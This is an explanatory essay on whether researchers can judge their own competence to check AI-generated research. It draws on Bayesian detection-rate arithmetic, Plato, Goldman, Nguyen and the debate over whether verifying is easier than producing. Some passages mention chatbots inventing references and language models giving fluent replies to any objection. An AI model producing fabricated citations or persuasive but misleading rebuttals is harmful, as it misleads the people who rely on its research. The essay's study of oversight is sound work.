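# Whether people can tell if they know enough to evaluate AI-generated research

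## What it takes to check research, and why the checker's own skill matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose experiments, summarise literature, analyse data, write proofs and assemble whole research papers. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a single unreleased model. Somebody has to decide how much of this output is correct, and in doing so they rely on their own judgement of whether they know enough to tell. Psychologists study such judgements about one's own judgements as part of metacognition.

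A physicist might read an AI-written paper in her own field, follow the argument to the end, repeat one of the calculations, look up some of the references and find nothing wrong. That is a fair reason to trust the paper if she is good at finding errors. Otherwise, the paper may be nearly as doubtful as it was before she read it, though the reading may feel the same to her either way.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe being in this position on a large scale. The two Purdue University researchers set groups of AI agents (language models that use tools and run in a loop) to work on optimization theory, their own field, and on areas of physical science that colleagues in their department study. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 possible papers, 22 of them complete drafts. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the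 part they checked, but they add that "Finding no error does not show that none remains". Their account gives a reason to take this warning seriously, because agents had found and corrected every error the researchers know of before any person looked at the work. In one case the agents first reported certified results for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by an agent, found that the program checking the certificates had accepted steps it should have rejected, and the count in the final draft is 203. The two researchers cannot say whether they would have noticed the problem themselves, because they did not review the same material independently.

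### The basic terms

AI-generated research is research produced mostly by an AI system. It may be an idea, a literature report, an analysis, a proof or a complete paper, and *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) sorts existing systems by roughly these stages. A proof counts as AI-generated research if a mathematician got it from a model and then tidied the wording, but not if she wrote it herself and asked the model to correct her English. Many cases fall in between. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades autonomy from level 0, where the AI performs only the calculations or searches that someone requests, to level 5, where it would choose the problems and carry out the research without human intervention. The more autonomously the AI worked, the less the checker can rely on having watched the research develop.

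Checking means judging whether a finished piece of research is correct. It differs from producing the research and from rating its quality. *The Denario project* (2025) describes both rating and checking papers written by Denario, an AI system. Specialists who knew the papers were AI-generated scored their quality from 0 to 10, and some gave an 8 or a 9. To check one astrophysics paper, the team that built Denario read it in detail and wrote code to reproduce its figures and claims. A reader can give a paper a high score without doing any of this work.

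Expertise in a field means reliably performing its tasks better than others do. An epidemiologist has expertise in checking epidemiology if she regularly finds more of the real errors than her colleagues do in the same papers. Her years in the job, degrees and reputation may or may not go along with that expertise.

A checker's detection rate is the share of the real errors in a piece of work that the checker finds. A false alarm is a sound step that the checker marks as an error, such as a correct statistical test that a referee takes for the wrong one. Measuring a detection rate requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers usually plant them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI systems that write reviews. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The best system wrote 512 comments in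 all, but Litvak did not establish how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were false alarms and how many pointed to real weaknesses in the original papers.

Giving each checker a single detection rate is a simplification. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that the detection rates of AI reviewers of astrophysics and machine-learning papers varied with the type of error and mostly rose as the errors became more blatant. People's rates plausibly vary in the same way. A biologist might catch nearly every mislabelled figure but hardly any misuse of a statistical model, so her average rate would mislead anyone who wanted her opinion on the statistics.

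Calibration is how closely a checker's stated confidence matches the share of her judgements that prove right. If she is 90 percent sure of her judgement on each of a hundred steps and ninety of those judgements prove right, she is well calibrated at that level. Discrimination is being more confident when right than when wrong. A simple measure of it, which appears in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, is average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong. A checker who averages 85 percent when right and 60 percent when wrong has a difference of 25 points.

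A person can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time and reports 70 percent confidence in every judgement is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her pick out the judgements that need a second look. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, argue for this reason that the two should be kept separate. They also point out that someone who performs at chance on a task with two possible answers cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones, because she is right only by luck. A checker who is guessing whether the steps of a proof are valid therefore cannot use her confidence to tell which guesses are right.

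### What a clean reading is worth

When a checker finds no flaws in a paper, how strongly that suggests the paper is sound depends on the checker's detection rate, and the difference can be calculated. Suppose that half of the AI-generated papers in a field are flawed, that each flawed paper contains exactly one flaw, and that checkers raise no false alarms. Two checkers each review the same 200 papers, 100 flawed and 100 sound. One finds 80 percent of flaws and the other finds 30 percent.

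| | Checker who finds 80% | Checker who finds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers in which the checker finds the flaw | 80 | 30 |
| Flawed papers in which the checker finds nothing | 20 | 70 |
| Sound papers in which the checker finds nothing | 100 | 100 |
| All papers in which the checker finds nothing | 120 | 170 |
| Chance that such a paper is flawed | 20/120 = 17% | 70/170 = 41% |

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write *p* for the share of papers that are flawed and *d* for the detection rate. The chance that a paper is flawed, given that the checker found nothing, is

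*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.8, this gives 0.1/0.6, so the better checker's reading cuts the risk from 50 percent to 17 percent. With *d* = 0.3 it gives 0.35/0.85, or 41 percent, so the weaker checker's reading reduces the risk only slightly. A detection rate of 30 percent is not unreasonably low, since human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors or weaknesses in controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise.

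A person might find 30 percent of flaws but believe she finds 80 percent. When she reads a paper and finds none, she puts the risk that it is wrong at 17 percent, when it is 41 percent. If she is willing to build on papers with up to a 20 percent chance of being wrong, she will build on this one, though by her own standard she should not. Her arithmetic is correct, and she need not have been lazy, because she finds only 30 percent of flaws even when she reads carefully.

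Maxim Topaz, a health researcher who works on medical AI at Columbia University, told the journalist 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that such tools invent references, so he checked every citation, and he noticed no problems over several rounds of revision. The journal's editor then queried one reference, which turned out not to exist. His experience shows that a careful specialist can miss the kind of error he is looking for, though one anecdote can't show how often this happens.

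Reading the paper again may not help the weaker checker much either, because she will still miss any error she lacks the knowledge to recognize. If her second reading were as good as a reading by a new person with the same detection rate and different blind spots, the risk would fall from 41 to 33 percent. Litvak found something similar in AI systems. Running the same model three times turned up no additional planted errors, while pooling all the different systems raised the catch from 71 to 93.

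Suppose the checker doesn't know how skilled she is, and thinks it equally likely that she finds 80 percent of flaws or 30 percent. Adding the two columns of the table gives 290 papers in which the checker finds nothing. Of these, 90 are flawed, so when she finds nothing, she should put the risk that the paper is flawed at 31 percent. She should also become a little less sure of her skill, because the weaker checker accounts for 170 of the 290 papers.

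The assumptions deserve a look, because real papers violate all of them.

Overrating one's own skill as a checker does more harm when more of the papers are flawed, and the share of flawed papers is rarely known. If only one paper in ten is flawed, the two risks after a clean reading are 2 and 7 percent, and the checker's skill makes little practical difference. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a much worse case, a screening of AI-written solutions to problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which only 63 of 200 graded solutions were correct. At that error rate, the risks are 30 and 60 percent.

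The more often a checker objects to sound papers, the less it means when she finds no fault in a paper. If she objects to 30 percent of flawed papers and also to 30 percent of sound ones, she has learned nothing, and the risk that a paper is flawed stays at 50 percent whether or not she objects to it. She may well feel rigorous because she has rejected so many.

The least realistic assumption is that a flawed paper has only one flaw. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an automated checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers from the field of AI, although only some were potentially substantive. If a flawed paper contains three flaws and the weaker checker has an independent 30 percent chance of finding each, she will miss all three only about a third of the time, and the risk that a paper is flawed after she finds nothing wrong falls from 41 percent to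 26 percent. But if all three flaws require knowledge she lacks, she will probably miss them together, and the risk rises back towards 41 percent. Even if she finds one flaw, the author may repair it and leave the others in place.

### Why AI-generated research puts more weight on the checker

The calculation also applies to papers by people, but readers of those papers have had other signs of quality, such as polished writing, an ambitious scope, and months of work that an author would be unlikely to spend on nonsense. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) uses a mathematical model of peer review to argue that such signs help distinguish good work from bad only while they are hard to produce, because otherwise weaker researchers can more easily imitate stronger ones. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but Achim also cites supporting evidence from Kusumegi and colleagues.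 They found that more sophisticated writing went with a higher chance of later publication among human-written manuscripts, but a lower chance among those written with AI help. A checker who treats fluent prose as a good sign in AI-assisted manuscripts would therefore do worse than if she ignored it.

A quick reading may also miss the flaws. *Science or Slop?* (2026) paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on the same problems, all of them accepted at leading venues, and found that the two groups differ measurably in how the reasoning connects across a paper. The study measured how much papers differed from human ones, not whether they were wrong. Still, a reader who takes one paragraph at a time could find each of them acceptable and never ask whether the experiment supports the conclusion, a question that requires knowing what the experiment could have shown.

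Careful checking also takes time. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) says that checking a dense proof line by line can take a human reviewer days. Gusev and Bernal Neira allow three working days for each of their 45 possible papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes, which comes to more than seven months for one person, and they suspect that this estimate is too low. People with that much to check skim, so the detection rate in the formula should be the rate for the reading they actually did. A checker who goes by how she performs on a good day with a single paper will overestimate it.

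### Three questions that people run together

People discussing whether someone is "qualified" to judge AI output often mix up how good the checker is, how good the checker thinks she is, and how anyone could measure either. An excellent checker may underrate her skill, while a poor one who knows she is poor can pass the paper to someone else without doing any harm. The person in the worked example goes wrong because her skill differs from her estimate of it, and she cannot discover this by rereading the paper.

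Measuring people's skill at checking research requires different evidence from measuring how skilled they think they are. Researchers can measure skill by having people check work whose errors somebody else already knows, either because an experimenter planted them or because they came to light later. Evidence of how skilled people think they are comes from their own reports. These may reflect self-assessment, an overall estimate of their ability in a field ("I would catch most errors in a paper like this"), or self-monitoring, which means noticing while working on a particular problem that they are unsure or out of their depth. A survey in which 90 percent of referees called themselves competent would be evidence only of their opinion of themselves. To learn whether that opinion is accurate, a study needs both kinds of data from the same people on the same kind of task. *Skill and self-knowledge*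 has this design. It uses one block of reasoning problems to establish each person's ability and a separate block to record performance, and it compares people's estimates of their own rank with their actual rank.

Other evidence concerns the tests themselves. Litvak says the most important limitation of his experiment is that planted errors may not resemble those that occur naturally. Fleming and Lau point out that difficulty matters too, because the same person will appear better at telling right judgements from wrong ones on an easy task than on a hard one. A checker who tests herself on undergraduate exercises may therefore overestimate how well she handles research papers.

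## Whether a person can know the limits of their own knowledge

A checker who finds no errors needs some idea of how often she catches them to know how much to trust that result. An argument in Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) suggests that she cannot get that estimate where she needs it most. In the dialogue, the Athenian aristocrat Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates supposes that such knowledge exists and asks what anyone could do with it.

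Socrates argues that knowledge of knowledge would do very little for a person. People know health through medicine, harmony through music and building through the builder's art. Someone who had only the knowledge of knowledge could tell that he knew something, but not what it was. He could not tell what other people knew either. To find out whether a man who claims to be a doctor really is one, he would have to judge whether the man's statements about health and disease are true and his treatments right. That takes medical knowledge, so only another doctor could do it.

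### The argument step by step

The same reasoning applies to a person who wonders about herself.

1. To tell whether someone knows a subject, one has to judge whether what they say and do in it is right.
2. Nobody can judge that without knowing the subject.
3. So only someone who knows a subject can tell whether anyone knows it.
4. "Anyone" includes oneself.
5. So someone who does not know a subject cannot tell whether she knows it.

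Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, and step 4 is hard to deny, so the argument depends on steps 1 and 2. (The Dunning–Kruger studies later looked for a similar pattern in people's test scores.)

People can sometimes tell that they lack knowledge without having to judge the quality of what they know. A person who knows no Hungarian finds this out when she cannot read the first line of a Hungarian text. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, separates statements that a novice cannot assess because she doesn't understand the words from statements that she understands but still cannot assess. A biologist who opens a paper on number theory will notice within a page that she doesn't understand it. She is more likely to overestimate her ability to evaluate a paper on the economics of vaccination, because she can follow every sentence.

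People can also discover that they don't know a subject by noticing contradictions in what they say about it. Rasmussen (2006) compares *Charmides* with Plato's *Apology*, in which Socrates differs from other people because he knows that he is worthless in respect of knowledge. If the argument in *Charmides* held without exception, it is hard to see how he could have found this out. His method of questioning people until they contradict themselves may partly explain how he did. A listener who knows nothing about war can still notice that a general has contradicted himself about courage. A checker can try this on herself by explaining why a step in a paper holds, then explaining it again the next day without her notes. If the two explanations conflict, she does not understand the step, but if they agree she has learned much less, since people can be consistently wrong.

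Socrates suggests that the knowledge of knowledge might still have a smaller benefit. Someone who has it and has also learned medicine might learn more easily and test other people more reliably on the subjects he has learned himself. Being good at judging one's own limits would then make expertise more useful, but could not replace it.

### Fields in which outsiders can see the result

Step 2 fails whenever people without the expertise can see how things turned out. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Today only someone with special training can assess it, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can see whether the eclipse happens. If many of a person's predictions like this come true, a novice who has learned no astronomy can conclude that the person knows something about eclipses.

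Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and he thinks their track records may be the best evidence she can get. A checker can use the same evidence about herself if her past verdicts were independently tested. Goldman adds that many of the questions experts answer have so many possible answers that luck is unlikely to explain their success. But there are only two possible verdicts on whether a paper is sound, so a checker who knows nothing will often be right. If she identifies the one faulty line in a 300-line proof and the author confirms it, that single success is good evidence of skill.

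Goldman's other kinds of evidence help less when a person applies them to herself. He cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A checker who hopes a result is true therefore has reason to distrust her own approval of it, but this doesn't tell her how well she judges results when she has no stake in them. Goldman also thinks a novice learns something from a debate in which one expert answers every objection and the other cannot. But he warns that quick, smooth replies are an unreliable sign of expertise, because practised debaters give them too. This is a bigger problem for a checker who argues with an AI system about a paper it wrote, because a language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, even a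 correct one.

Agreement with other readers is reassuring, but its value depends on how they reached their opinions. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show when a second opinion adds something to the first. Let *H* be the claim that a paper is sound, and suppose that two readers, X and Y, both accept it. The strength of their joint evidence for *H* is

[P(X accepts | *H*) / P(X accepts | not *H*)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, *H*) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, not *H*)].

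Suppose researcher X accepts 90 percent of sound papers and 30 percent of flawed ones. X is then three times as likely to accept a sound paper as a flawed one, so X's acceptance raises the probability that a paper is sound from 50 to 75 percent. If researcher Y is equally accurate and makes mistakes independently of X, Y's acceptance raises it further, to 90 percent. But if Y goes along with X 80 percent of the time whether or not the paper is sound, Y's acceptance adds no evidence and the probability stays at 75 percent. If two researchers learned statistics from the same textbook, the second one's acceptance may add almost no evidence that a paper is free of the textbook's mistakes.

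In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. The example above does not depend on the general principle, because it stipulates that Y follows X equally often in both cases. Whether real colleagues behave like Y is a factual question, so a checker who wants reassurance from them has to ask whether they would have caught what she missed.

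### Fields in which only experts can recognise experts

How far Plato's argument holds therefore depends on the field. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if ordinary adults can recognise its successes, as they can in car repair or aeronautical engineering, and "subtle" if they can't. Number theory is a plausible example of a subtle field, since Nguyen says he cannot tell a good proof in it from mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders may still have reason to trust a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. For instance, nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work.

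A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such link. Step 2 holds there, and a person needs expertise in the field to recognise it in others. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples, and that philosophy may be another.

Few scientific fields are complete islands, but individual checkers can't infer much about their own competence from this. Planes rarely crash, which is good evidence that aeronautical engineering works, but not that a particular engineer would notice a wrong assumption in a simulation of airflow. She learns about her own competence only when something tests her verdicts, and a claim in a research paper can go untested for years even in a very practical field. Nguyen allows for such cases, saying that high-end finance before the mortgage crash may not have been a true island, but was so hard for outsiders to check that it may have worked like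 one for a time.

Nguyen also objects to dividing people into those who know a field and those who don't. The philosopher Michael Cholbi had argued that nobody can use moral experts, because anyone able to recognise one doesn't need one. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice have partial expertise, which they can use to find someone better. In one of his cases, a person knows that he is a poor judge of racial sensitivity and defers to a friend on it, because the friend judges well on the moral questions that both of them can assess. In another, a student's academic adviser keeps producing arguments that the student had not thought of and that, after some reflection, he finds better than his own. The student learns that the adviser knows more than he does and where his own thinking falls short.

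The student's discovery gets round Plato's argument without any outside test, because he could recognise the adviser's objections as good once he heard them, even though he could not have produced them himself. A checker can discover her limits in the same way if someone else reads the same papers and tells her what she overlooked. Otherwise, she may not learn for years that she overlooks anything.

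A checker with poor enough judgement will dismiss good objections, accept bad ones and seek out advisers who share her mistakes, and each adviser will make her more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and he stresses that it can happen to someone who is neither lazy nor acting in bad faith. One possible remedy is to listen to everybody without first deciding who is reliable. Nguyen reports that in Bert Baumgaertner's computer models this helped only if the agents who were more often right were also more confident. He calls that assumption wildly implausible for people.

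### Where competence ends inside one's own field

Most papers a trained researcher reads fall only partly within her expertise. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a way to describe this partial expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, fluency in the field's language and arguments without the ability to do its work.

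Collins himself acquired interactional expertise by spending decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In one test, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine other physicists from the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins. In this small test of one unusual sociologist, the physicists could not recognise a fellow physicist from written answers alone, although Plato takes it for granted that craftsmen can recognise a fellow craftsman.

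Goldman similarly distinguishes two senses of "expert." In the strong sense, experts know a great deal about a field's primary questions, such as whether a drug damages the kidneys. In the weak sense, which he also allows, they know only about the secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* treats this weak expertise as ordinary expertise about a narrower subject, the field's literature. On that view, someone who is excellent at judging whether a paper describes a debate fairly may still be poor at judging whether its own analysis is correct.

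People with interactional expertise probably have particular trouble noticing its limits. Someone may have spent years successfully explaining a method to students, asking good questions about it at seminars and following the answers. None of this required her to find a mistake in an actual analysis, so it couldn't have shown her that she can't.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne studies a related failing in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). He defines trespassers as experts in one field who pass judgement on questions in another where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who recommended large doses of vitamin C against disease. Many trespassers don't notice what they are doing, because a question can seem to belong to one field when answering it takes evidence and skills from several.

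Research would stop if nobody crossed these borders, and everybody is a trespasser on a question that spans four fields, but this is mainly a reason to work with people from the other fields. A more serious objection is that a field's border deserves respect only if its members have real expertise. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, despite their credentials. A statistician who tells a whole field that it misuses significance tests is an outsider there, but she knows more than the insiders about the point in dispute. Fields are too coarse a unit for deciding who is trespassing, so it is better to ask which skills a particular claim requires and whether the person judging it has them.

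### An epidemiologist checks an AI-written cohort study

An epidemiologist who has studied drug safety for fifteen years might receive an AI-written paper reporting that long-term users of a stomach-acid drug develop kidney disease more often than other people. The AI system used the records of 40,000 patients for a cohort study, which follows a group of people over time and compares those who took the drug with those who did not.

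| Part of the study | What she can do with it | A mistake it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Study question | Could do it herself | "Long-term use" covers anything from six weeks to ten years |
| Causal design | Could do it herself | The analysis counts the time before the first prescription as time on the drug |
| Survival model | Could only discuss it | The model assumes that the drug's relative effect stays constant, and it doesn't |
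| Code | Could not judge it | A faulty merge drops patients who died before their second blood test |
| Laboratory assay | Could not judge it | One hospital changed its way of measuring kidney function halfway through |
| Cited literature | Could judge the epidemiology, could only discuss the kidney physiology | An animal study used doses far above what patients take |

She is well qualified to judge the design. Patients count as users only if they stay alive and healthy until their first prescription, so an analysis that treats this waiting time as time on the drug makes the drug look safer than it is. She has found this mistake, which epidemiologists call immortal time bias, in other people's papers and has had to design her own studies to avoid it.

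The survival model is riskier for her to evaluate. It estimates how much faster one group develops the disease than the other, while allowing for patients who leave the study early. She has read hundreds of such estimates and can explain to a student what they mean, but a statistician fitted the models in all her own papers. She knows to ask whether the drug's relative effect stayed constant over the years. If she reads in the paper that a test found no problem, she will probably be satisfied, although she couldn't say whether it was the right test or whether the system ran it correctly.

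She knows that she cannot read the code, so she is unlikely to vouch for it. She also knows that she is not a chemist, but it may never occur to her that the paper's assay raises a question for one. Hospitals estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and different methods of measuring it can give different readings for the same sample. A switch from one method to another can therefore look like a change in the patients' kidneys. Someone who has never worked with these measurements would not think to ask whether the hospital had switched methods.

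Made-up rates can illustrate the effect on her overall verdict. Suppose again that half of such papers contain one flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of the six parts. She finds 80 percent of flaws in the two parts she could do herself, 30 percent in the survival model and the literature, and none in the code and the assay. Her detection rate for the whole paper is (80 + 80 + 30 + 0 + 0 + 30)/6, or about 37 percent. If she finds no flaw, the chance that the paper has one is 39 percent. If she assumes that she detects flaws in every part as well as she does in study design, she will estimate that chance at 17 percent.

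She can do better by also asking a statistician who reads code. If he finds 80 percent of the flaws in the model and the code, the share of all flaws they find together rises to 58 percent, and the risk that remains when they find none falls to 29 percent. She can choose him by looking for someone whose comments on study design she finds good, as the person in Nguyen's example did. This assumes that people who are good at study design are usually good at survival models too, which is plausible but far from certain.

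She can also understand some tests without being able to program. For example, she could ask someone to run the code on invented data from patients for whom the drug makes no difference. If the code repeatedly reports clear harm, something is wrong with it. If it reports none, it has passed one test, but that test would not reveal the changed assay.

A reader has to rely on someone's word for the parts of a paper that she can neither judge nor test. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to decide whom to believe when experts conflict. She can assess the issue herself or assess how reliable the experts are. The first is extremely unpromising because training gives experts a large advantage. The second may also be hard with an AI-written paper, unless someone has recorded how often the system that wrote it gets survival models or laboratory data wrong.

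### Whether checking takes less skill than producing

The rates in this example are based on the assumption that she checks well only where she could do the work herself. If checking is generally much easier than producing, that assumption is too pessimistic, and step 2 of Plato's argument is weaker than it looks. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether checking is much easier, because people will have to supervise AI systems that do work those people could not do themselves.

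Many examples support the optimistic view that checking work is easier than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* mentions sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve and almost no time to check, and the code behind a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, cites similar experiences: reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, investigators often catch a fraud with a small fraction of the work it took, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it.

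John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks such examples mislead because people pick tasks that happen to be easy to check. Theoretical computer science has a precise version of the dispute. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Wentworth points out that this doesn't show that checking is easier than solving for problems outside NP. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

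Anyone with a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers, but someone who sees only the product will find it extremely hard to confirm that it has just two prime factors. Confirming this is easy if the person who made the product also supplies the two primes. The difficulty of checking therefore depends partly on what the producer supplies, and a checker can send back work whose reasons she cannot follow. In the extreme case, the producer supplies a formal proof, in which a computer can check every step.

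Christiano and Wentworth also disagree about how much a checker has to catch. Wentworth says reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write papers under such a rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough for delegation. He may well be right about an employer who hands out hundreds of tasks and can stop using whoever cheats. But a researcher who wants to build on one paper gets little reassurance from a checker who misses most flaws.

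The optimists have a stronger case when someone points out the error. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the speaker concedes that people are not very good at finding bugs in code, but expects to find it much easier to tell whether a bug that a model points out is real. Christiano says the same about security holes. Nguyen's student relied on this ability, and it could help the epidemiologist too. If an AI reviewer tells her that a hospital changed its creatinine test mid-study, she can call the lab to check.

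A reader who confirms one reported error has not established that no others remain, so she can't yet call the paper free of errors. She could keep asking the reviewer for objections and have the authors fix the ones she confirms. The paper would probably improve, but she would not know when to stop. There will also be some objections she can't judge. If the reviewer says that the survival model needs a different test of its main assumption, she may be unable to tell whether the error is real.

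In *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), Wentworth applies the same worry to hiring experts. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year an English farmer protected his wife and sons by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid for any treatment in Europe, but he had no way to pick the one that worked from the remedies on offer. This is the same problem as Plato's doctor and quack. It also shows that a visible result helps only if somebody looks for it in time. Anyone could have compared how people with and without cowpox fared in an epidemic, but the king would have needed to know that cowpox was worth testing and to have the comparison before he fell ill.

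Christiano's case therefore requires that someone or something points out the flaws, and that the checker can recognise them once told and can refuse work she doesn't understand. Wentworth's requires that there are important flaws that nobody has pointed out and that a reader without the right background wouldn't think to look for. Both sets of conditions can hold for a single paper. In the kidney study, the epidemiologist could confirm a design mistake as soon as anyone mentioned it, but could miss the change of assay however long she read.

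In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) ranks kinds of research by how easy they are to evaluate. Work that aims to raise a measurable score is the easiest. Ordinary empirical science is harder, but experiments and replications can correct mistaken judgements about it. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or the analysis of risks that have not yet occurred, is the hardest, because often no experiment or proof can settle a disagreement. This ranking fits Nguyen's account, since conceptual work is also the closest to a cognitive island. The kidney study falls in the middle. Another team could repeat it with records from other hospitals, but until one does, the epidemiologist has only her own reading and the opinions of the people she chose to ask.

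## Why years, degrees and reputation measure expertise poorly

The epidemiologist's reading is useful only if she has enough expertise, and advice to researchers who use AI usually stresses expertise too. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 articles on research with AI and sorted the skills they described into eight groups. "Domain expertise and oversight of AI outputs" had the most mentions, 123, more than twice as many as the next group. Knowledge of how AI systems work had 16. The counts are rough because the reviewers added their own count to an AI tool's count of some of the same articles without removing duplicates.

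Ribeiro and colleagues say that a researcher needs "sufficient" expertise to recognise errors, but they do not say how much is sufficient or how to measure it, and they leave assessing these skills to future studies. In their example, someone who uses a language model to summarise studies needs enough expertise to notice when the summary misrepresents a finding. This defines enough expertise as whatever lets her notice the errors, so a researcher who has noticed none still can't tell whether she had enough. One article they quote warns that misleading statements are hard to detect when the tool's abilities exceed the user's skills, but the quoted passage does not explain how to tell when that has happened. The review calls its second-largest group of skills "metacognition", but uses the word to mean deciding when and how to use AI.

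Without a measure of expertise, people judge it by what they can easily find out, such as someone's years in the field, degrees, titles and reputation among colleagues. The studies below compared these signs with performance in medicine, the life sciences and economics. They tested how well people treat patients, estimate facts or forecast results. None tested how well people find errors in research, so the findings apply only by analogy to people checking AI-generated research.

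### Years in practice

Researchers can compare what doctors know and do with accepted standards of care, which makes doctors a good group in which to study the effects of experience. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 59 articles that related doctors' years in practice or age to their knowledge, adherence to standards or patients' health. The articles contained 62 separate evaluations.

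| How doctors with more years in practice performed | Number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome | 32 |
| Worse on some outcomes, no different on others | 13 |
| Better up to a point, then worse | 2 |
| No different | 13 |
| Better on some outcomes, no different on others | 1 |
| Better on every outcome | 1 |

All twelve studies of medical knowledge found that doctors who were older or had trained earlier knew less. In one, 1,211 cardiologists, internists and family doctors answered questions about treating heart attacks. Those under 40 were more likely to know which treatments improve survival, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited.

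The evidence that patients suffer as a result is weaker. In the strongest study, which covered 39,007 heart-attack patients and 4,546 doctors, mortality rose by 0.5 percent for each year since the doctor graduated. That estimate is less than twice its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it.

Choudhry and colleagues counted results without combining them statistically, so the table shows the direction of the association but not its size. It also doesn't show that individual doctors get worse over time, because the older doctors may have trained differently, before evidence-based medicine became common. If so, today's young doctors may not fall behind in the same way. Many of the studies also measured whether doctors followed current recommendations, which favours people who learned them recently. Experienced doctors may have better judgement in complicated cases, but nobody had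 rigorously tested this.

The results do not favour beginners either. One of the two studies in the third row followed 454 physicians and found the most appropriate care among those with 6 to 15 years in practice. A checker with 25 years of experience may know her field's data better than any younger colleague but still judge its statistics by what she learned as a student. Her years in the field are no evidence that she would notice if an AI-written paper misused a method that became common ten years ago.

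### Standing among colleagues

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether people can judge how good their colleagues are, rather than just how experienced. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people from fields such as epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology, who ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. Participants briefly described their training and current work, in some workshops for only about a minute each. Everyone then privately scored everyone present, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would answer factual questions about the workshop's topic. They then answered five to ten such questions, compared and in most cases discussed their answers, and answered again.

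The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. People's scores for themselves correlated at 0.85 with the average scores their colleagues gave them (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation). In every workshop, colleagues gave higher scores to people with more years of experience.

Their scores predicted poorly who would answer well. With positive values meaning that better-regarded people were more accurate, the correlations for the final answers ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 across the six workshops, and none was statistically significant. These results don't show that reputation is worthless, because better-regarded people did somewhat better in four workshops, and the groups were too small for correlations of that size to be statistically significant. The average correlation, weighted by group size, is about 0.18, which would mean that reputation accounts for roughly 3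 percent of the variation in accuracy.

Burgman and colleagues conclude that qualifications and experience are often poor guides too. Their evidence for this is less direct, because they publish correlations with accuracy only for peer ratings.

People's own ratings closely match their colleagues' ratings, but the two may not be independent. In the workshops, people agreed almost as well about strangers as about colleagues they knew, presumably because everybody was going by the same short summary of a career. If a checker's department also judges her by her career, its view that she is good at finding errors adds little to her own, though she may count it as separate evidence.

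### Rank, citations and field

Rank and citations might indicate expertise better than a one-minute introduction does, because universities examine a person's work before awarding a professorship and researchers cite work they find useful. DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested this in *Predicting Experimental Results* by asking 208 academics in economics and psychology to forecast the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. The two economists varied one paragraph of the instructions to create 18 versions of the task, which offered, for example, a bonus for every 100 points or a comparison with other workers. They told the academics the scores for three versions and asked them to forecast the other fifteen.

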